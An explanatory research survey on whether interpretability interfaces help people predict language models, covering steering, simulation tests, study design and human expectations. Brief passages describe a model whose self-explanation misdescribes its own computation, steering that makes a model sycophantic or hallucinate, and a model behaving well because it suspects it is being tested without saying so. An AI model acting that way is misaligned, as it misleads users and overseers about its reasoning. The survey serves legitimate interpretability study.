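# Do interpretability interfaces help people predict what language models will do?

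## What it means to predict a language model by understanding its causes

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it on very large amounts of text instead of writing its rules of behaviour by hand, and during training it learns its own ways of solving problems. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in its research summary *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do.

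Interpretability research tries to find out why models behave as they do. An interpretability interface is a display or tool that shows a person information about the causes of a model's behaviour, or lets them change those causes and watch the effect. Understanding is hard to measure directly, so researchers often measure prediction instead. Someone who understands what drives a model should predict its behaviour in unseen cases more accurately than a comparable person relying on intuition.

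### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same question can therefore get a different answer when asked again, so a prediction about a model is usually about how often it will do something.

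A language model turns input text into output probabilities by computing intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers search the activations for features, which are directions or components that they take to represent one concept. Single neurons, the individual units of the network, rarely represent one concept. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) notes that one neuron is active for many unrelated features. It provides sparse autoencoders for the company's open Gemma models, which are extra networks that researchers train to split activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance, so researchers guess a feature's meaning from the passages where it is active. One feature in the set is active on "hot" in "hot cakes" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", and apparently has to do with idioms.

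Researchers can also steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) compared a model's activations when its responses showed a trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery), with its activations when they did not. The difference gave a direction *v* for the trait. Steering replaces an activation *a* with *a* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. Adding the sycophancy direction made the model flatter its user, and adding a "hallucination" direction made it invent information. A trait's direction also gives a trait score, a number for how strongly the activations point along that direction.

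### A mistake about random numbers

A small programming error shows what is at stake in explaining a model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a study that puts AI agents in the place of human predictors, came across it in the answers of Gemma-3-27B, one of Google DeepMind's open models. The prompt asked for an explanation of a 50-line animation script, and the script contained this function:

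```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` produces a fraction from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For the call `randomNum(10, 2)`, the code multiplies that fraction by 10, rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer gave the range as 2 to 9. The parameter names are misleading because `max` is really a multiplier and `min` an offset, so an answer based on the names instead of the arithmetic will put the top of the range too low.

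Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs of the original prompt. When the researchers renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` and left the rest of the code unchanged, the error appeared in 1 of 30 runs. They concluded from their full set of experiments that names suggesting a range, such as `upper` and `lower` or `max` and `min`, trigger the mistake, while neutral names, such as `a` and `b` or `multiplier` and `offset`, suppress it. They treat the measured effect of each edit as established and the written explanation as possibly incomplete.

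### Four kinds of interface

The available interfaces would give quite different information to a user who saw only the original answer and wanted to know where the mistake came from.

Highlighted inputs mark the words in the prompt that most affected the output, usually with colours or scores. LIME, a widely used method of this kind, makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and uses the weights as scores. For the animation script, a good highlighter would colour `max` and `min`. The user would still have to work out why those words matter, for example whether the effect comes from the exact words or from the impression of a range that they give.

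A self-explanation is the model's own written account of why it gave an answer. Its advantage is that readers can generalise from it, because it is ordinary prose. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use the explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks", from which a reader would expect the model to answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. The reader supplies the fact that pigs are omnivores, and if the model's answers do not reflect that fact, the prediction fails even though the model has been consistent with its explanation.

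A model's explanation of its answer may also misdescribe the process that produced it. Anthropic researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel computations, one estimating the sum and the other computing its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one.

Displays of internal state show what the activations represent. Some list the active features, and others chart trait scores, as does the interface in *Neural Transparency* (2025), built for people designing their own chatbots. A newer type produces sentences. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model describes an activation in writing and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone; training favours descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues ran such a tool on the `randomNum` case,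 and it described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max". That description fits the mistake well but does not identify the parameter names as its cause, and the researchers found that such outputs almost never state a causal link. The descriptions can also be false. Anthropic reports that they sometimes contain details absent from the text the model was processing.

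Tools for intervening let the user change the input, as when the researchers renamed the parameters, or the activations, and see what happens. Anthropic gives an example of changing activations. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is, Claude computes an intermediate step that represents Texas. When researchers replaced the Texas concepts in the activations with California ones, the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Anyone with a web browser can use tools like this on the public site Neuronpedia, which has a steering page and hosts a demonstration of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). *Gemma Scope 2* covers every size of Gemma 3, including the 27B model that misread the function.

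An intervention settles the case the user tried. What it teaches about untried cases depends on what the user concludes from it.

### Correlation and the effect of a change

Suppose someone has read many of Gemma's code explanations and noticed that the range comes out wrong whenever this formula appears. The observation may be accurate, but in the scripts this person has read, the formula always came with the names `max` and `min`, so they can't separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the names. They must now predict what Gemma will do with two new sets of names. The table compares their prediction with those of two other people, who both saw the renaming experiment but drew different conclusions from it.

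| What the person has concluded | `upper` and `lower` | `multiplier` and `offset` |
|---|---|---|
| The error goes with this formula | Error | Error |
| The words `max` and `min` cause the error | No error | No error |
| Names that suggest a range cause the error | Error | No error |
| Reported result | Error | No error |

The person who knows only the correlation gets `upper` and `lower` right, but by luck, and gets `multiplier` and `offset` wrong. The person who thinks the specific words `max` and `min` are the cause gets `multiplier` and `offset` right but `upper` and `lower` wrong. This belief is causal and agrees with the renaming experiment, but it is too narrow. Only the person who thinks range-like names are the cause gets both cases right, and both cases are needed to tell the three people apart.

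Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung is whether A correlates with B, the middle rung is whether changing A changes B, and the top rung is whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence for a claim on one rung is not enough to justify a claim on a higher rung. For example, a correlation between A and B does not show that A causes B, because some other factor could cause both.

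Researchers can make the same mistake about activations inside the model. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusals, where a model declines a harmful request. Researchers may be able to tell accurately from certain activations whether the model is about to refuse. But changing those activations might not make the model refuse, because an earlier stage of processing could be driving both the activations and the refusal. To find out, researchers have to set the activations to a chosen value and count the refusals. Even a positive result holds only for the conditions they tested, and it may fail on a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for hypotheses that researchers cannot tell apart using a given set of interactions with a model. After the renaming experiment alone, "the words `max` and `min`" and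 "names that suggest a range" belong to the same class.

A user therefore needs a predictive causal model, meaning an understanding of what drives the behaviour that is good enough to predict what a given change will do. The belief that range-like names cause the error, for example, contains nothing about neurons or features, and a person could reach it by editing prompts without looking inside Gemma. The harder requirement is that the belief must also hold for names the person never tried.

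### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Researchers call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. The two standard tasks for testing this come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, a programmer may correctly work out that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11, but that prediction is wrong if the model gives a different answer.

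Counterfactual simulation starts from an input whose output the person has already seen. In the original version, the person says what would have to change for the model to produce a different, desired output. If asked how to get Gemma to state the animation script's range correctly, a good answer would be to rename the parameters `a` and `b`. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allowed for "related variants", one of which has become common. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) showed people an already edited input and asked what the model would output, because this is easier to do at scale than collecting people's own edits.

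The task has a compact notation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). A model *M* receives an input *x* and gives the answer *y* = *M*(*x*). The experimenter alters the question to make a new input *x*′, and the model's answer to that is *y*′ = *M*(*x*′). A predictor *P* then tries to name *y*′ twice, before and after seeing an explanation *e* of the original answer:

- without the explanation, the prediction is *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′);
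- with the explanation, it is *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′).

The explanation has helped if predictions match *y*′ more often once the predictor has it.

"Counterfactual" has a looser meaning in simulation tests than on Pearl's ladder of causation. On the ladder's top rung, a counterfactual concerns an outcome that nobody observed, whereas experimenters can run the edited prompt and record what the model does.

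The two tasks also test somewhat different knowledge. Someone who knows only that Gemma usually gets this function wrong can do well at forward simulation by always predicting an error, as long as the new scripts resemble the old ones. In counterfactual simulation, the same strategy fails when an edit removes the cause of the error. The counterfactual task is therefore a better test of whether someone has a predictive causal model, although much depends on which edits the experimenter chooses.

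### Predicting, feeling sure and trusting

An interface might make people better at predicting a model, make them feel that they understand it, or make them trust it more, and it can have one of these effects without the others. Doshi-Velez and Kim list causality and trust as separate aims. They use causality to mean that when someone predicts how a disturbance will change the output, the change occurs in the real system, and trust to mean that users have confidence in a system. Their example of a trusted system is aircraft collision avoidance, which they also name among the systems that need no explanation. People can have good reason to rely on such a system even if they can't simulate it.

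Feeling that you understand a model is also an unreliable guide to whether you can predict it. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well explanations revealed the reasons for a model's behaviour, and did not find that the ratings predicted how much the explanations helped. The same could happen with `randomNum`. A user who reads that Gemma is "generating a random integer between min and max" may well feel that they understand its answer, because the phrase matches both the code and the wrong answer, but they could still have no idea what Gemma will do with `multiplier` and `offset`.

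Better prediction can lower trust. Someone who has learned that range-like names trigger the error will rightly check Gemma's account of any function with such names. So a rise in trust is hard to interpret by itself. Participants who used the *Neural Transparency* display trusted the system more than those with an ordinary chatbot interface, but the way they revised their designs stayed the same.

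## How to test whether understanding carries over to new cases

A sound test of whether an interface improves people's predictions starts with everyone predicting the model's behaviour without the tool. The experimenters then randomly assign people to a tool group or a control group, and both groups learn about the model. Finally, both groups predict held-out cases, which nobody saw or could try out while learning. Each step rules out a different way of scoring well without understanding the model.

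### From the first predictions to the held-out cases

The first round of predictions measures what people can do from intuition alone. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use an interpretability tool are probably more technical than people who don't, and might have predicted better anyway.

The control group has to repeat the whole procedure, including the second round of predictions, because people get better at an unfamiliar task with practice. Hase and Bansal tested the same people on the same questions before and after showing them explanations. They had no group that took the test twice without explanations, so practice could account for part of any gain. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, gave their control group the same two sessions without the trait-score display they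 were testing. Practice then affects both groups, so comparing them removes its effect.

The control group should also see as many of the model's outputs as the tool group. Someone who spends half an hour steering a model might see fifty extra answers, and could learn a lot from them even if the tool showed nothing else. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, point out that many earlier comparisons of interactive and static explanations did not control for this difference. Researchers can pair each tool user with a control participant who sees the same prompts and outputs, but not the highlights, features or scores.

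Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used a different remedy in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. Their participants studied classifiers, models that labeled hotel reviews as genuine or fake. All participants could edit the reviews and see how the classifier's output changed, but only the tool groups saw highlighted words. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so they saw outputs for about 225 different texts.

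Giving the control group equal information includes telling them simple facts about the model. In *Neural Transparency*, people predicting without help tended to overestimate a chatbot's desirable traits and underestimate its undesirable ones. A display could raise their scores just by showing that the model is more sycophantic than they thought, but a single sentence could do the same. If the control group gets that sentence, any remaining benefit from the display must come from something more specific.

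A test case can be too similar to one from the learning phase even if it isn't an exact duplicate. Someone who has seen Gemma get the range right with parameters named `a` and `b` can easily guess what will happen with `x` and `y` in the same script. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which trains AI models on questions about prompt edits, avoids this problem by splitting the data by prompt. It holds out 200 questions from 72 prompts and removes every other question about those prompts from the training data, which leaves 4,520 training questions from 584 prompts. Experimenters can do the same with people by testing them only on prompts that did not appear in the learning phase.

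### With the display and without it

What a test measures also depends on whether people can still see the display and whether they already know the prompts. The table shows three conditions, with Gemma's `randomNum` mistake as the example.

| Test condition | Example question | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Display visible | The highlights for this script are on screen. Will renaming `max` and `min` change Gemma's answer? | The person can read the display |
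| Display removed, familiar prompts | You studied this script earlier. Will a pair of names you never tried change the answer? | The person has kept some knowledge of this script |
| Display removed, new prompts | Here is a dice program you have not seen. Will renaming its parameters change the answer? | The person has learned something about the model that transfers |

A person may predict well by reading the display without understanding the model, and then fail when the display is removed. Their predictions are still useful if the display will always be there. Some displays, however, come close to giving the answer. A LIME explanation includes an estimate of the model's output, so a person who sees one for the test input can simply copy it. Similarly, in one of Karny and colleagues' tasks, people rated a chatbot's traits next to a display of the scores that the researchers used to mark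 the ratings. The researchers describe that task as mainly a comprehension check.

Testing people without the display shows what they have retained. In one of Arora and colleagues' experiments, people edited reviews to reverse the verdict of a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word. People who saw the weights highlighted succeeded on 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% for the control group. Once the highlights were removed, the two groups succeeded about equally often (16.0% and 15.0%), though the group that had seen them still lowered the classifier's confidence slightly more.

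A drop like this can also mean that people forgot what they had learned. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants had trouble remembering the examples by the time of the test, so Arora and colleagues put one test review after every two training reviews. Letting people keep notes would be another way to tell whether they forgot or never understood.

New prompts are the hardest condition and the best test of a predictive causal model. Someone who succeeds on the familiar script may know only that this script is sensitive to names. To succeed on the dice program, they need a belief about Gemma, such as that range-like names cause the error, and they have to recognise that it applies. New prompts also vary in how similar they are to the original. A second random-number function is more similar than a program that sorts dates, so success on the function is weak evidence that someone would succeed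 on the date-sorting program.

### Why people may not run the edit during the test

A person who can run an edit during the test does not need to predict its effect. If asked whether renaming the parameters will correct Gemma's answer, they could rename them, run the prompt a few times and write down the result. They could score almost perfectly without understanding why the edit worked.

Karvonen and colleagues enforced this rule with their AI predictors, which could read the model's activations but could not change them or the prompt. They ruled out changing activations because steering a model can approximate the effect of editing its prompt, and so reveal much of the answer.

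In a human study, people only need to be barred from running the edits they will be tested on. They can run as many other edits as they like while learning, which may be a good way to learn. Arora and colleagues' editing task partly let people measure the model's verdicts instead of predicting them, because they apparently still saw live verdicts after the highlights were removed and could proceed by trial and error. The same study also had people guess each verdict before they saw it, which is a cleaner test of prediction.

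Karvonen and colleagues accept that predicting these outcomes has no direct use, since in practice anyone with access to the model could run the edit. They treat the test as a stand-in for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They also note that some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, so they compare each tool with a no-tool baseline instead of with 100%.

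### Scoring the predictions

Before scoring anyone's predictions, experimenters need to know how each edit to a prompt affects the model's behaviour. Because the model's answers vary between runs, they have to run the original and edited prompts repeatedly and compare how often the behaviour occurs. Karvonen and colleagues ran each prompt 30 times. They counted an edit as a change if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as a non-change if it moved by at most 15, and excluded edits in between.

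The gap reduces the risk of mistaking chance variation for a real change. If a behaviour occurs half the time, a rate measured from 30 runs has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13 points. A 20-point change could therefore easily be due to chance, but a 50-point change almost certainly is not.

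Suppose a test contains *C* edits that change the answer and *N* that do not, and a person correctly identifies *c* of the changes and *n* of the non-changes. The main measures are:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | (*c* + *n*) / (*C* + *N*) |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × (*c*/*C* + *n*/*N*) |
| Brier score | average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability of a change and *o* is 1 if the change happened and 0 if not |
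| Root mean squared error | √(average of (*r* − *s*)²), where *r* is a person's rating and *s* is the measured score |
| Uplift | accuracy with the tool − accuracy at the no-tool baseline |
| Difference-in-differences | (tool group after − tool group before) − (control group after − control group before) |

The Brier score suits tests in which people give probabilities, and lower scores are better. Someone who says there is a 70% chance of a change scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

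Root mean squared error suits ratings on a scale, such as how empathetic a chatbot is, and again lower is better. Squaring makes large misses count for more. With six traits, being wrong by 0.1 on every trait gives an error of 0.10, but being wrong by 0.6 on one trait and right on the others gives 0.24. If *s* is a trait score computed from activations, a low error means that people agree with that score, which may not match the chatbot's behaviour.

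### An example in which accuracy misleads

In a hypothetical test of 100 prompt edits, 30 change the model's answer and 70 do not. The last row of the table represents a person who ignores the questions and always answers "no change".

| | Changes identified (of 30) | Non-changes identified (of 70) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 12 | 56 | 68% | 0.60 |
| Tool group | 18 | 50 | 68% | 0.66 |
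| Always "no change" | 0 | 70 | 70% | 0.50 |

The two groups were equally accurate, and both did worse than the person who ignored the questions. But the tool group found six more changes than the control group, an increase of 50%. It also got six more non-changes wrong, which is why the totals came out equal. The tool group is about 6 points ahead on balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of edit equal weight.

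The tool group must have been better at telling the two kinds of edit apart, because saying "change" more often would not by itself have improved balanced accuracy. The tool group said "change" 38 times and the control group 26 times. If the control group had switched 12 of its 74 "no change" answers to "change" at random, it would on average have found about 3 more changes and wrongly flagged about 9 more non-changes, and its balanced accuracy would have fallen to 0.58.

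Whether the tradeoff was worthwhile depends on the purpose. A developer looking for the cause of a bug may be willing to check a few extra edits to avoid missing the right one. Experimenters can avoid the problem by using equal numbers of changes and non-changes, as Karvonen and colleagues did, which makes accuracy and balanced accuracy the same. They should tell both groups the proportions, or people will spend part of the test working them out.

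Researchers can also use the first round of predictions to account for improvement that happens without the tool. Suppose the control group's balanced accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.60 and the tool group's rose from 0.58 to 0.66. The tool group gained 8 points, but the control group gained 3 without the tool, so the difference-in-differences is 5 points.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a study with AI predictors, also divide uplift by the room left for improvement:

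(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

With balanced accuracy in the same formula, the tool group closed about 14% of the gap between the control group's score and a perfect score. Measuring the share of the gap closed makes it easier to compare tests of different difficulty, but it assumes that a perfect score is possible. When the control group's score is already high, small random differences also change the result a lot.

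### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If every answer came from a different person, the number needed in each group would be roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,466

Each person usually answers many questions, and someone who does well on one tends to do well on others, so twenty answers from one person carry less information than twenty answers from twenty people. To allow for this, researchers take the number of answers they would need if all answers were independent and multiply it by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per person and *ρ* is the correlation between answers from the same person.

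If each person gives 20 answers and the correlation is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 2,860 answers, or 143 people, for a total of 286 people. The correlation is a guess until someone runs a pilot study, and a correlation of 0.10 would raise the requirement to 213 people per group. At 0.05, asking each person 100 questions lowers the requirement to 88 people per group, but no number of questions lowers it below 74. Adjusting for first-round scores can also reduce the number of people needed, by about a quarter if those scores have a correlation of 0.5 with final scores.

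By this standard, some well-known studies are small. Arora and colleagues had about 25 people in each group. They estimated that LIME had zero effect on people's guesses, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −5.5 to +5.4 points. Hase and Bansal collected about 200 answers for each method and type of data, which gave margins of error of roughly 9 points or more. When studies of this size find no clear effect, a 5-point gain is still possible.

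The questions are a sample, as the participants are. If everyone answers the same 20 questions, a tool may look good because it happens to suit those 20. To account for this, Hase and Bansal resampled both people and questions when calculating their margins of error, and Arora and colleagues divided participants among five sets of test reviews.

### How the choice of questions can create or hide uplift

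Even a large, well-controlled study can mislead if its questions are badly chosen. When an edit hardly changes the prompt, people can usually predict correctly by guessing that the answer will stay the same, so the tool can add little. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports this problem with near-paraphrases, and the opposite problem when a new question changed a condition that the explanation had not covered. Suppose a tool adds 10 points on questions where a relevant condition changes and nothing on near-paraphrases. A test with equal numbers of each will show an uplift of 5 points, while a test with nine near-paraphrases for every condition change will show an uplift of 1 point. Researchers should therefore report uplift separately for each type of question.

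Unstable behaviours also make uplift harder to detect. In one example from Karvonen and colleagues, trivial changes to the prompt change the name of a story's main character from "Sarah" to "Anna". They do not expect anyone to predict such effects at present, so including them adds noise and moves every group's accuracy closer to chance. The researchers removed vague cases like this, repeated each edit to see whether its effect recurred, and dropped edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, filtering the questions and balancing changes with non-changes reduced 4,433 candidates to 1,294. Because filtered results apply mainly to behaviours with clear causes, Karvonen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the unfiltered questions and reached the same conclusions.

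Edits that don't change the model's behavior need to be chosen as carefully as those that do. If they are obviously irrelevant, such as an extra space at the end of a prompt, everyone will predict their effect correctly. Karvonen and colleagues took theirs from hypotheses that an AI investigator had thought worth testing but that turned out to be wrong. They also had another AI describe the edits without knowing the results, so that the wording would not give the answers away.

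People may also predict a model's answers well by solving the problem themselves and assuming that the model will get it right. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in AI predictors. The model under study had got half of the test items wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% without seeing any explanations or examples of the model's behaviour. They must have matched at least 40% of the model's mistakes, presumably because they found the same items confusing. The paper recommends including many of the model's errors and choosing tasks that general knowledge cannot solve. Detecting fake hotel reviews fits the second recommendation fairly well, since people succeed only about 60% of the time.

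A test question can also depend too much on facts about the model that its explanation doesn't cover. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a person has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't include that weight, so a wrong prediction doesn't show that the explanation was bad.

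Tool builders can also create uplift by accident when they write the questions themselves. Someone who has spent months studying a model's features will tend to think of edits that those features respond to. The risk is lower if other people choose the questions before anyone has used the tool on those prompts.

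## How well people predict language models without any tool

People who have never seen an interpretability interface can still predict some of what a language model will do. To show that an interface helps, a study has to find that people predict more accurately with it than without it.

### Generalising from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people form expectations about language models. In each one, a participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question *q* correctly, then saw a model's answer to a different question, *s*, and could revise the estimate. The researchers call the rule that connects what people see to what they then expect the "human generalization function". They write it as *b*(*q* | *s*), the belief a person holds, after seeing the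 model's answer to *s*, that it will answer *q* correctly.

The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Of these, 57 were MMLU tasks on academic and professional subjects, and 22 were BIG-Bench Hard tasks designed to be difficult for language models. The survey did not name any model.

When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate. To find more informative pairs, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and drew most of the next stage's questions from those pairs.

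They then tested how predictable people's reactions were, using 492 new pairs with at least eight responses each. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a pair that changed people's beliefs gets a higher score than a pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. BERT reached 0.81. A formula that used only whether the model answered *s* correctly reached 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised that to 0.69. People evidently respond to what the questions are about, consistently enough for a program to learn the pattern.

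Mistakes change people's beliefs about a language model more than successes do. On average, BERT predicted a 0.46 chance that a person would change their belief after a wrong answer and a 0.32 chance after a right one. One participant's reason for revising an estimate was "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

Consistent expectations can still be wrong. In a smaller experiment with chemistry questions and logic puzzles, participants saw answers from both people and language models without knowing which were which. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy when the answers came from people, but the relationship was much less clear when they came from language models. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, so the comparison is rough.

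### Why a more capable model could do worse

Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to illustrate how misjudging a model's abilities can lead to errors. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people would expect to be easier. A user might trust the first model only with arithmetic and the second with all three subjects. If the user asks each model an equal number of questions in every subject they trust it with, the more capable model gets a third of its questions wrong and the less capable one gets none wrong.

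To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs would match the performance of eight of them. If *y* is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and *b* is the person's belief that it will be right, the score for one question is:

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

The first term rewards confidence in right answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. A larger *α* suits a user for whom mistakes are more harmful. Such a user relies on the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible total, so a perfect score is 1.

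| Model | Score at the 50% threshold | Score at the 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. GPT-4 probably does worst there because it answers more of the first questions correctly, and each correct answer makes people more confident about other questions, including those it will get wrong.

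However, the reversal is weak evidence about people. GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only 0.013 at the 99% threshold, and the beliefs in this analysis are BERT's estimates of what people would think. No participant chose questions to give to a model. All eight models are also long out of date, so the ranking is now of historical interest. The imaginary example still shows that a model can become more accurate without becoming easier to predict.

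### Expecting the earlier answer again

Someone who has seen a model answer one prompt may expect the same result from a similar prompt. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, participants who saw a correct answer to a puzzle about soccer players swapping positions became more confident that the model would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording. Llama-2 (70B) solved the first puzzle but failed the second.

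In a prediction test, this shortcut means always answering "no change", which scores well when few of the edits change the model's answer. A group that scored 80% with a tool would do worse than the shortcut if 90% of the edits left the answer unchanged, but much better if only half did.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on everyday causal reasoning and found that minor changes to a prompt often caused both people and models to fail.

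### Substituting one's own answer

People who solve the problem themselves and expect the model to get it right will predict better as models improve. If the model answers 95% of the questions correctly, someone who always knows the right answer will predict 95% of its answers, and a tool can add at most 5 percentage points. But this method misses all of the model's mistakes, which are often what users most want to predict.

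People who don't know the answer to a question also have trouble judging whether a model got it right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. This task differs from forecasting because participants could already see the answers. Most had no specialist knowledge of the subjects, and on the multiple-choice questions participants chose the model's answer as their own 82% of the time.

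With ordinary explanations, the 122 participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC (here, the chance that a right answer receives more confidence than a wrong one) was about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities they gave to possible answers, reached 0.75 to 0.78. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives a similar range, 0.70 to 0.85, for realistic factual questions across several methods and models. So the models' probabilities contained useful information about their mistakes that people could not get from the text.

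Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second set of experiments, with 179 participants, the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of the model's confidence. People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers analysed only the cases in which such wording matched the model's confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

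When a question has no right answer, people seem to predict a model's choice from their own preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), 300 people made nine economic decisions, such as how many tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted the average choice that GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the true figure. The table shows three of the tasks. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

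| Task | Average human choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine tasks, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In the betting task, people expected GPT-4o to bet slightly more than they themselves did, but it bet far less than they did.

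Participants' predictions also tracked their own choices. A participant who gave away 10 tokens more than another predicted, on average, that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. To check whether participants were just repeating their earlier answers, the researchers included a new version of the giving task with 200 tokens. Those who had been more generous in the other versions again predicted more generosity from GPT-4o. Participants with more experience of AI tools were no more accurate.

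He and colleagues later asked another 300 people to predict the choices of other participants. These people relied on their own preferences to a similar degree, but their predictions were much more accurate. In the 100-token giving task, for example, they predicted an average gift of 23.9 tokens, and the true average was 20.1. If everyone predicts their own choice, the average prediction equals the average human choice, so relying on one's own preferences works well for predicting a group of people. It will work for a language model only where the model's choices are close to the human average.

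### Reasoning as if about a person

People also tend to assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this assumption on 414 problems from an international school mathematics test, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard the problems were for people.

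The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results relied on how hard the problems were for humans. They lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem. After seeing ChatGPT fail, they lowered their expectations more if the problem was easy for humans. Failing an easy problem suggests low ability in a student, but that inference was misleading for ChatGPT.

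Feedback did not fully correct the assumption. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and saw after each one whether their pick had solved the problem. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to choose humans for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants ended up with that policy, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box".

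Presentation alone caused the difference, so it could also affect tests of interpretability interfaces. A display full of charts may make a chatbot seem less like a person, and so improve people's predictions even if the information in the charts is useless. A control group that sees an equally mechanical display with uninformative content would show whether this had happened.

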